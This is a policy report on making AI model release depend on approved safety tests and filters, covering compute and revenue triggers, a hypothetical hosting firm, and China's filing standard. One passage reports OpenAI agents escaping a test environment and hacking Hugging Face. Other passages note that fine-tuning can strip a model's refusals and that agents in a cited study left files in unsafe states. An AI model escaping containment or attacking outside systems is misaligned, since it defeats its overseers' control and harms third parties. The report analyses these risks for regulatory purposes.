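# Making AI model release conditional on evidence of approved safety tests and filters

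## What it means to make release depend on evidence of testing

A release gate is a rule that forbids anyone to release or run an AI model until they have provided specified evidence about its safety. The evidence usually concerns a test of the model, a filter that screens users' requests, or both. In the United States, manufacturers already may not sell a new drug or a new type of airliner until a federal agency has examined the test results and given its approval. The practice is much newer for AI. China's filing system for public chatbots acts as a release gate. The United States has no statute that requires a release gate for AI, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill of December 2026, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime.

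Permission to release a model goes by several names. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how well governments control AI, groups approval, licensing and filing requirements under one indicator. Here, "licence" covers all of them.

The company that needs the licence may not have built the model. A developer trains a model or changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An operator runs a model for users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but many firms only operate models. For example, a small hypothetical hosting company called Tarnside wants to sell access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Tarnside did not train the model; it downloaded the weights and rented chips to run them. Because the model can provide a good deal of information about biology, Tarnside plans to add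 a filter to catch requests for help with a biological weapon.

Tarnside's role can also change. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball lists hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate ways of distributing it, and counts anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further, usually on a narrow set of examples) as the developer of the result. Under that draft, Tarnside could go from operator to developer by spending a few days tuning the model for customer service.

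### A test before release, a filter on every request

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI in the United States, says that such tests typically include benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and open-ended conversation with the model. An evaluator might ask Tarnside's model several hundred questions about growing and altering pathogens and have biologists grade the answers. An approved evaluation is one that the regulator accepts as evidence.

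A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate program that runs alongside the model. It reads each request, each answer or both, estimates how likely the text is to be harmful, and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. The model itself stays as capable as before. If Tarnside lowers the threshold, the filter blocks more would-be poisoners but also more microbiology students. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of a model also hinders good ones.

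A test result describes one version of a model and stays true of that version, at least under the conditions of the test. A filter protects people only while the operator leaves it on, and an engineer can disable it in a minute. An evaluator can test Tarnside's model without its filter, find that it gives dangerous answers, and then test it again with the filter on. The second result applies to the service customers will use, but not to copies of the model that people download and run without the filter.

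### From application to penalty

Tarnside would first need to determine whether the rule covers the company and its model. Proposals often set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. *Certified Safe* sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a figure taken from a 2023 executive order, and exempts models trained with less.

If the rule does cover Tarnside, the company looks up which tests and filters the regulator requires, carries them out and collects evidence. The evidence could be a signed declaration by a director, an outside auditor's report, or a record that the computer hardware itself produces. Somebody then decides whether the model can be released. A refusal need not be final. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a scheme in which a regulator who finds the results unconvincing can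 ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training of the model.

Under a gate, a model can't be released until the regulator approves it. Several American bills instead give an official the power to block a dangerous model, so the model is released if the official does nothing. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) criticizes the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 for allowing release by default. Auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model, but nobody would have to decide beforehand whether the public should get it.

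Approval is followed by checks that the model customers use is the one the regulator approved, with the filter on, and by penalties if it isn't. Anderljung and colleagues list the usual penalties, from public naming and fines to loss of the licence. *Certified Safe* warns that an applicant might falsify its results, leave out the safeguards it promised, or win approval for one model and then deploy another.

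### Four grades of rule

Rules about testing differ in how much they ask for, and the less a rule asks for, the more it leaves to trust.

The mildest is a disclosure rule, which requires companies to publish their safety practices. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A framework is a company's own account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. The public has to trust that the company follows the framework and that its measures are good enough, and the documents don't always give grounds for that trust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% on whether it had shown its safeguards to be sufficient. The company had described a process for checking them, but only for models it was not considering for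 outside release.

An access rule goes further by requiring the developer to give the state access to the model before release. As Sexton described the American position in August 2026, companies could submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, but did not have to. Making submission compulsory would stop companies from opting out, but the public would still have to trust the testers to find the problem in time and the company to act on what they found. Finding problems in time would be hard for CAISI, whose $15 million budget Sexton considers too small for systematic work.

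A process gate allows release only after the developer proves that a test or filter ran. Tarnside would get its licence by showing that it had put the regulator's list of, say, 1,000 dangerous requests through its filter, even if the filter had let 130 of them through.

An outcome gate also requires a stated result. If the pass mark is 950 out of 1,000, Tarnside fails and has to improve its filter before release. This type of gate requires the least trust, but we still have to trust that the thousand requests resemble what a real attacker would type, that 950 is the right pass mark, and that Tarnside did not build its filter around those requests.

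A much older case shows that a process gate can do little good when nobody has chosen the right test. *Certified Safe* retells the story of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a common strep drug that an American company put on sale in 1937. The company's own laboratory had tested it for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company could have truthfully shown that it tested the product before release. Congress responded in 1938 with an outcome gate, a law that required evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale.

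Some proposals would have the developer write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can address dangers that no benchmark yet measures, but the regulator then has to judge an argument rather than compare a score with a pass mark. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast.

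### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made a cautious case for licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They said that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and warned that a robust set of evaluations did not yet exist.

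A regulator could require a licence to deploy a model widely or a licence to develop one at all. Deployment licences have the more familiar precedent, which is drug regulation. The argument for adding development licences is that a model can do damage before its launch, because a thief can copy the weights and the developer's own staff may already be using it heavily. Development licences have precedents too. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

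*Certified Safe* turned the general idea into a procedure, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. It has five phases, from early design to after deployment. Each ends in a "gate", the aviation agency's term, and the developer may not continue until a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" agrees. Before training, the developer submits the model's design, a training timeline, its safety measures, its security arrangements and a forecast of how capable the model will be at several points in training. The developer has a reason to forecast honestly, because guessing too high means paying for safeguards it didn't need and guessing too low risks a halt in training. During training, the developer and the agency draw up a list of requirements for release, with an experiment for each. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write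 a complete list.

Belfield's September 2024 paper sets out four phases: risk assessments before large training runs, better security, reports from data centres, and finally "release gate regulation". Belfield expected the gate to grow out of existing practice. Companies would share their own safety results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and eventually regulators would authorise release based on those tests. Governments could also limit access to advanced chips to companies that take part. That gives them some influence over a company training an enormous model, but probably little over Tarnside, which needs far less hardware to run a model that already exists.

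By August 2026 Sexton was arguing for mandatory vetting as an urgent fix. Sexton wanted models that fail review kept off the market, and wanted the review to be continuous, reversible, and public where possible. Sexton based this argument more on the government's recent conduct than on future dangers. In June 2026 the government had used an export-control order to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, which Sexton saw as proof that officials already held a veto and were using it without a settled procedure. Industry was also moving toward mandatory testing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted compulsory alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before deployment. Stanciuc adds that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind.

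### Why act before release, and what else a state could do

The main argument for requiring evidence of testing before release is that some harms are permanent. In 1937 inspectors recovered 234 gallons of the unsold elixir, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

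The argument is different for a hosted service like Tarnside's, because Tarnside can switch its model off in an afternoon. But it can't take back a recipe that a customer has already read, or undo an outbreak that follows from it. Since the weights are public, a gate on Tarnside protects only against people who couldn't run the model themselves. That was most people in 2023, at least, when Anderljung and colleagues observed that frontier models seldom ran on consumer hardware. The case for a gate is therefore strongest when a developer is about to publish dangerous weights, and weaker, but still real, when a company wants to host weights already in circulation.

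Anderljung and colleagues themselves supply much of a serious argument against this requirement. Developers have learned a great deal about their models by releasing them to some users and watching, because users find abilities and failures that laboratory tests missed. Tests before release can't catch what only use reveals, and a slow approval process delays its discovery. Sexton's answer is to release models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Developers can then still learn something from use while fewer people have access, although a small group of careful users will presumably miss things that a large and careless public would find.

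One alternative is liability, where the state lets companies release what they like but makes them pay for the damage. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Liability's advantage over a gate is that no official has to know in advance which test matters, and the company, which knows its model best, bears the cost of a mistake. But it works badly for the largest harms. *The Frontier Act* (2026) treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A firm of Tarnside's size would go bankrupt long before it had paid for that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster than a $50 million one.

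Disclosure is the other main alternative, and it's cheaper for everyone. Regulators, customers and journalists learn what a company says it does, which they need to know under any system, but disclosure doesn't stop a release. Ordinary supervision falls between disclosure and a gate. The law sets safety standards, and an agency fines those who break them. Anderljung and colleagues note that this kind of enforcement, too, comes after the fact.

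Legislators can combine a licensing gate with liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A law that does both has to settle how much protection a licence gives a company in court. Suppose Tarnside passes every approved evaluation and keeps its filter on, but a customer still uses the model to make a weapon. If the licence is a full defence, Tarnside has no reason to do more than the tests require. If it is no defence at all, Tarnside has paid for a licence and still bears all the risk that the regulator picked the wrong tests.

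## Which models and which operators need a licence

Before Tarnside pays for any tests, it has to find out whether the rule applies to it. That depends on the rule's trigger, the fact about a model or a company that creates the duty to apply for a licence. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires an annual review of its own definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the reviewers must consider. The legislature wants a company to be able to tell, before it trains or deploys a model, whether the law covers it. It also wants the answer to be simple to work out and possible for someone outside the company to verify.

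Counting the operations in a training run meets those criteria better than any other licensing trigger, but it may not identify the dangerous models.

### Counting training operations

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate the number of operations, known as training compute, in advance as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Suppose the model Tarnside downloaded has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate comes to 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

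That figure falls between the two best-known thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, regulators presume a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which brings extra obligations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did the 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. So EU law presumes that Tarnside's model poses systemic risk, but the model doesn't count as a frontier model in California.

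The higher line has looked much worse since 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If a release gate had used California's line, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without applying for a licence.

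"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more compute. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, and its company-wide duties continue. But if licences were required model by model, its smaller models would not need one.

A legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, as the EU has, but it would have to keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient. Nesov guesses that the training improvements of 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, a threshold meant to catch the capabilities that once took 10^26 operations should already have dropped to about 3.3 × 10^25. Each cut would also cover older models that were trained inefficiently with a lot of compute. More pessimistically, backslashN concluded that computing clusters too small for anyone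 to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has established.

### Getting the capability without the compute

Developers can also get under a threshold on purpose. Ansari summarises four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified.

- **Fine-tuning a smaller model.** The developer starts from a model below the line and trains it further on, say, biology papers. It may then match a much larger general model in biology, for a tiny amount of extra compute.
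- **Reusing components.** The developer joins trained parts of existing models together. The operations that produced those parts appear in somebody else's accounts.
- **Model expansion.** The developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, so that the bigger model starts with what the smaller one had learned.
- **More computation at run time.** The developer leaves the weights alone and lets the model work longer on each question, or try it many times.

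Better accounting can solve part of this problem. Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model, so the earlier compute still counts after a model is expanded. But applying this rule requires knowing how much compute the earlier model used, and developers of open-weight models don't always publish that.

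A threshold based on training computation doesn't account for computation at run time, which adds nothing to the training total. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on one try in 20. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and a program that can recognise a right answer can then pick it out. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Repeated sampling works best in programming, where a computer can check each answer by running it. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen can check answers only in a laboratory, so the gain there is probably smaller, although longer reasoning could still help.

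Ansari thinks compute thresholds remain useful as a pre-screen for deciding which models to examine more closely. That seems right in principle. A pre-screen can catch some harmless models, since the closer examination will clear them, but it must not miss the most capable ones, and a threshold of 10^26 now misses several of those.

### Testing a model to find out whether it needs testing

An alternative is to license models according to what they can do. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), California's fiscal adviser, describes a proposed state initiative that would cover companies above a certain scale if their systems exceed a capability threshold that a new commission would define.

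But somebody has to measure the capability first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes what this can involve for biological weapons. Evaluators ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. If a regulator required that study only of models that give novices serious help, Tarnside couldn't know whether it had to run the study until it had run it. A capability trigger therefore doesn't meet California's wish for an early, simple answer, and it gives a company that would rather not apply for a licence a reason not to measure what its model can do.

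The regulator could avoid this circularity in several ways. It could make everyone run a short screening test, perhaps 200 written questions on virology, and require the full study only above a certain score. The screening test would take Tarnside an afternoon, but it would miss a model that does poorly on written questions and well once it has search tools and time. The regulator could also let an operator rely on a study someone else has already run on the same weights. This suits open-weight models particularly well, since otherwise fifty hosting companies would repeat the same work. Or an official could name the models one by one, as in the American designation of "covered frontier models".

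Another candidate measure is pretraining loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on it. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model, before reinforcement learning, can compress text. A lower loss means a better model, and Kaplan agrees that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can measure it without running any dangerous experiment, which avoids the circularity.

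But Kaplan also finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they could help a poisoner. And if the developer published only the finished chat model, Tarnside would have no raw model to measure.

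### Revenue, users and uses

Lawmakers often add a size test to spare small companies the cost. Most of SB 53's obligations apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised this revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill.

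Revenue is easy to verify but is a poor measure of danger. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale has no revenue. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* covers that case with other measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees in AI work. Tarnside, with a dozen staff and perhaps $4 million in sales, would fall below all of these thresholds. The legislature anticipated this gap in its findings in *California SB 53* (2025), warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

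The number of users is an even worse trigger for a release gate, because nobody knows it until after the release. Ball's draft statute requires a developer whose products minors may foreseeably use to publish a description of its model's intended behaviour once it averages 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months. That threshold makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as a chatbot's effect on teenagers, but a biological attack needs only one user. Developers also can't count sessions when people download the weights and run them at home.

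A trigger based on use has the opposite weakness. It suits products with a declared purpose, and Ball's draft also includes a trigger of this kind, which requires anyone who develops a language model designed primarily for children to publish the behaviour description, however small the company. But it misses dangerous uses that no developer would declare, such as helping with weapons. Tarnside's stated purpose is to sell general access to a model, and the dangerous use comes from a customer.

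### Which company in the chain

Another firm may fine-tune the developer's model before it reaches Tarnside, and someone else may build an application, such as a homework helper, on Tarnside's service. A rule has to specify which of these parties applies for the licence.

The developer is the natural applicant when the licence depends on evidence about what the model can do, because it has the training records and usually the money, and one study would cover every copy. But it can't guarantee that a filter is still working once other people run the weights on their own machines. The developer of an open-weight model may also be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

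Fine-tuning a model weakens the developer's evidence that it is safe. A model that refused to discuss toxins may stop refusing after a little further training. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while controls outside it, such as a host's filter, can survive. A licence for the original weights should therefore not pass automatically to an altered version. But people fine-tune models constantly, mostly for routine purposes, and a regulator couldn't examine every altered version.

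Lawmakers have tried to separate major changes from minor ones by compute. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Tarnside's customer-service tuning, on a billion tokens, would take about 6 × 10^20 operations, or one part in 20,000 of the original run. A similar effort could be enough to strip out the model's refusals, so a compute threshold can miss small changes that affect safety.

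Only the host can show that a filter is running, since it receives the requests and sends back the answers. The application builder knows more about the customers, but it normally sees neither the weights nor the filter, and there are far more application builders than hosts. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who would start with duties on upstream companies and voluntary guidance for these downstream firms, and regulate the downstream firms directly only later. That approach is reasonable for a homework helper but less so for an application that connects the model to laboratory equipment, because the evaluators never tested that combination.

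A sensible rule would require each company to provide evidence about what it controls. Whoever last changed the weights would be responsible for the capability tests, and whoever runs the service would be responsible for the filter. Tarnside could then rely on the developer's test results until it fine-tuned the model.

Legal responsibility for harm could be assigned in the same way. Ball's draft would have courts consider who had "material control", meaning the practical ability and legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. Tarnside has both over its hosted service, while the original developer, having published the weights, has neither. The draft creates no presumption either way, so a court could still find that the developer had been careless in publishing. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 imposes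 no downstream liability on developers. If an anonymous person fine-tunes the weights and runs them at home, only that person has material control, and the victims may never find out who it is.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model on its own work for months before selling access to it, and a rule about release doesn't apply during that time. Models can do harm in that time. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

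Existing texts place only light requirements on internal use. Frontier developers in California send the state periodic summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Ball's draft would require the largest developers to describe how they manage such risks. Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo that finds the EU AI Act covers systems a company deploys internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the obligations would apply while such a model is running.

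Extending the licence requirement to internal use raises the same circularity problem, because developers have to run a model to test it. A rule against running a model without test results would need an exemption for testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. At that stage, a regulator could ask for evidence about containment and security. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that go some way in this direction, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and verified protocols for shutting models down.

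### What the existing definitions would do with Tarnside

None of the main Western laws or bills requires a regulator's approval before a general-purpose model is released. But a legislature that wanted to require approval would probably borrow their definitions, which would then determine who needs a licence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several of them. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, while SB 1047 also covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

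| Text | Main trigger | Who has duties | Tarnside as host | Tarnside after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Provider of the model | Missed | Missed, since the change is far below a third of the original compute |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Developer | Missed | Missed |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Developer | Missed | Missed |
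| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developer, compute provider, auditor | Missed | Missed |
| Ball's draft | $1 billion in AI research spending over 36 months, 25 million monthly users, or a model for children | Developer | Missed | A developer, but with no duties unless the model is for children |

The model exceeds only the European threshold, and the systemic-risk duties there fall on whoever trained it. A bigger model wouldn't change much for Tarnside. If the original training run had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, Tarnside's fine-tuned version would count as a frontier model under SB 53, because the total includes the original run. Tarnside still wouldn't be regulated as a frontier developer, even though it offers the model to the public, because that term covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing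 power themselves.

Ball's draft produces an odder result. Fine-tuning makes Tarnside a developer, but the spending and user thresholds exempt it from every duty. If Tarnside tuned the same model as a reading tutor for eight-year-olds, it would have to publish a description of the tutor's intended behaviour, with an annex on protecting minors, but it would still have no duties concerning pathogens.

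California's newest recommendations might apply to Tarnside, depending on whether they cover all AI companies or only developers. The governor promises baseline standards for "all AI developers" in the announcement's headlines and for "all AI companies" in its text. Tarnside is an AI company, but it doesn't become a developer until it changes the weights. Among the rules already in force, China's filing system comes closest to covering a business like this one.

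A legislature might leave Tarnside out on purpose, since licensing one small host does little when the weights are public. But that is a reason to license every host of a dangerous model or none, regardless of revenue. The licence requirement could instead depend on the weights. The regulator would keep a public list of open-weight models found dangerous in tests, and anyone selling access to a listed model would need a licence for its filter, whatever their size. Tarnside or an outsider could check in a minute whether the requirement applied, which is what California asked of a trigger. Fine-tuning is again the weak point, because an altered copy no longer matches the listed file. The rule would have to cover models derived from a listed one, and a company that wanted to hide where its model came from could make that hard to prove.

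## Choosing the required tests and filters and setting the pass mark

Once a rule covers Tarnside, the company needs to know what evidence the regulator wants. Legislators can require a fixed list of tests, a stated result that the operator may reach by any method, or the best methods available at the time.

### Three ways to write the requirement

With a fixed list, the regulator might publish 1,000 dangerous requests and tell every host to run them through its own filter. Tarnside would know what to do, could probably afford it, and could compare its score with other hosts' scores. But people who want to get past filters keep finding new phrasings, while the list stays the same until somebody revises it. A company with a better test also has no reason to run it.

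A performance standard sets the result a filter must achieve, such as blocking at least 95% of dangerous biology requests and no more than 2% of harmless ones. Tarnside could meet that standard with a list of keywords, a small classifier or a second language model. This leaves room for better techniques, but the regulator still has to choose the test requests used to measure those rates, which is as hard as before.

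The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Under the code, companies define their own tiers of risk from measurable capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do. A duty to follow the state of the art doesn't go out of date, but it works badly as a release gate, because an official has to say yes or no before release and experts often disagree about which method is best. Tarnside, with its dozen staff, couldn't easily tell whether a technique published last month had already become compulsory.

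Legislators can combine these approaches. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an early version of a bill on 3D printers, the state would have set a performance standard for detection software and would have had to update it whenever a substantially better technique appeared. That looks like the most workable arrangement for a filter like Tarnside's, because the regulator keeps up with the research and the applicant has a number to meet.

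### China's filing system

China has had a release gate with detailed tests for several years. Its legal basis is Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023. The article applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means public chatbots and similar products. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with registries run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

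The Interim Measures are vague about what a good assessment looks like, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the detail. The authorities issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it isn't legally binding by itself. But Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, expected it to become binding in practice because applicants use it to prepare their filings.

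A Chinese version of Tarnside would probably have to file. The standard defines a service provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, regardless of who trained the model. A February 2024 predecessor had a clause requiring companies that built on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities. Some readers took that as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The drafters removed the clause, and the final text only encourages providers to disclose which foundation model they use.

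According to Bit Wise, the applicant submits three documents: its rules for data annotation (how staff label the examples used in training), its list of blocked keywords, and its set of test questions. The applicant also runs the standard's tests or hires an outside agency to run them, though industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody had hired one. The authorities then run their own tests on the model before launch, and these may differ from the standard's. An applicant therefore needs good results on the published tests, but they don't guarantee approval.

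#### What the provider has to build

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

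The provider then prepares three kinds of tool.

- **A keyword library** of at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and social risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The provider updates it at least once a week.
- **Question banks**, updated at least monthly. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. A second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, ethnicity and health.
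- **Classification models** that sort text into categories and cover all 31 risks. Providers generally use them to clean training data and to score answers.

The assessor samples from the banks and from the training data. CSET's translation gives the following minimum samples and pass marks.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each medium (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
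| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data for each medium | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank, scored by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

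The last test is a sensible addition because, without it, a company could pass the others with a model that refuses everything. The two refusal marks appear only in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% mark is in the main text.

In practice, the requirements seem to be stricter than those in the table. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, says the regulator's provincial offices often expect more. NetEase recommends a main bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%.

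The standard treats the model and the filter differently. The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that catches bad answers wouldn't improve the score. The provider must also use keywords, classifiers or other means to screen what users type, and must set rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. But the assessor checks this requirement by reading technical documents and interviewing staff, and the standard gives no minimum catch rate. In this report's terms, China has an outcome gate for the model and something closer to a process gate for the filter. Tarnside's whole safety plan rests on its filter, but the standard would set a numerical pass mark only for its model.

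After an "important" update, the provider has to repeat the assessment in-house. The standard doesn't define "important".

#### What the system screens for

The system mainly screens for content the Chinese government doesn't want people to read. The keyword library and the bank of questions to refuse need to cover only 17 of the 31 risks, the ones involving politics and discrimination. In an overview of Chinese standards, CSET (2025) describes the draft as focused on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which includes pornography, hate speech and defamation as well as criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

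Helping someone make a biological weapon isn't one of the 31 risks. A grader might put it under promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but no rule requires the provider to write any questions about pathogens. The February 2024 predecessor told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise notes that the predecessor gave no further details and that the drafters of the national standard deleted the passage. The final version also omits it.

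Zhang and colleagues point out that the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document updated in September 2025, covers both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But the framework isn't binding, and the tests used for filing measure neither risk. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add evaluations for catastrophic risk. China could do this through its existing filing process, and adding a question bank would be a much smaller change than creating a licensing system.

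*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had filed 663 language models under the system by 1 December 2025. The researchers also tested 20 models, mainly on a public set of 2,100 questions from Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, one of the organisations that drafted the standard. Five of the 11 foreign models, including models from the Claude and GPT families, met the compliance threshold. So a well-behaved general model can apparently meet most of the requirements without preparation for the Chinese market, though it does worst on the ideological questions.

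The tests suit a chatbot better than an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. The standard defines the service as generating content such as text, images, audio and video, and its pass marks apply to answers. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office agents that could read and edit files. Each of the 157 scenarios began with harmless edits, and all except the control scenarios later introduced a risky one. The study counted a failure only if the agent left a file in an unsafe state, which happened in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 40% of the scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, compared with 8.9% on such risks in a separate text-only benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of tool use, but it is still a good reason for a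 regulator to set a separate test and pass mark for agents, and to inspect what they do to the files.

### What a sample of 300 questions can detect

A pass mark sounds more precise than it is, because the score depends partly on which questions the assessor happens to draw. Take the Chinese refusal test, with 300 questions and a 95% mark. The model passes if it wrongly answers no more than 15. If it wrongly answers a share q of all such questions, and the draws are independent, its chance of passing is

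P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(300 − k), summed over k = 0 to 15

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 300. The formula gives these results:

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 97% | 98% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

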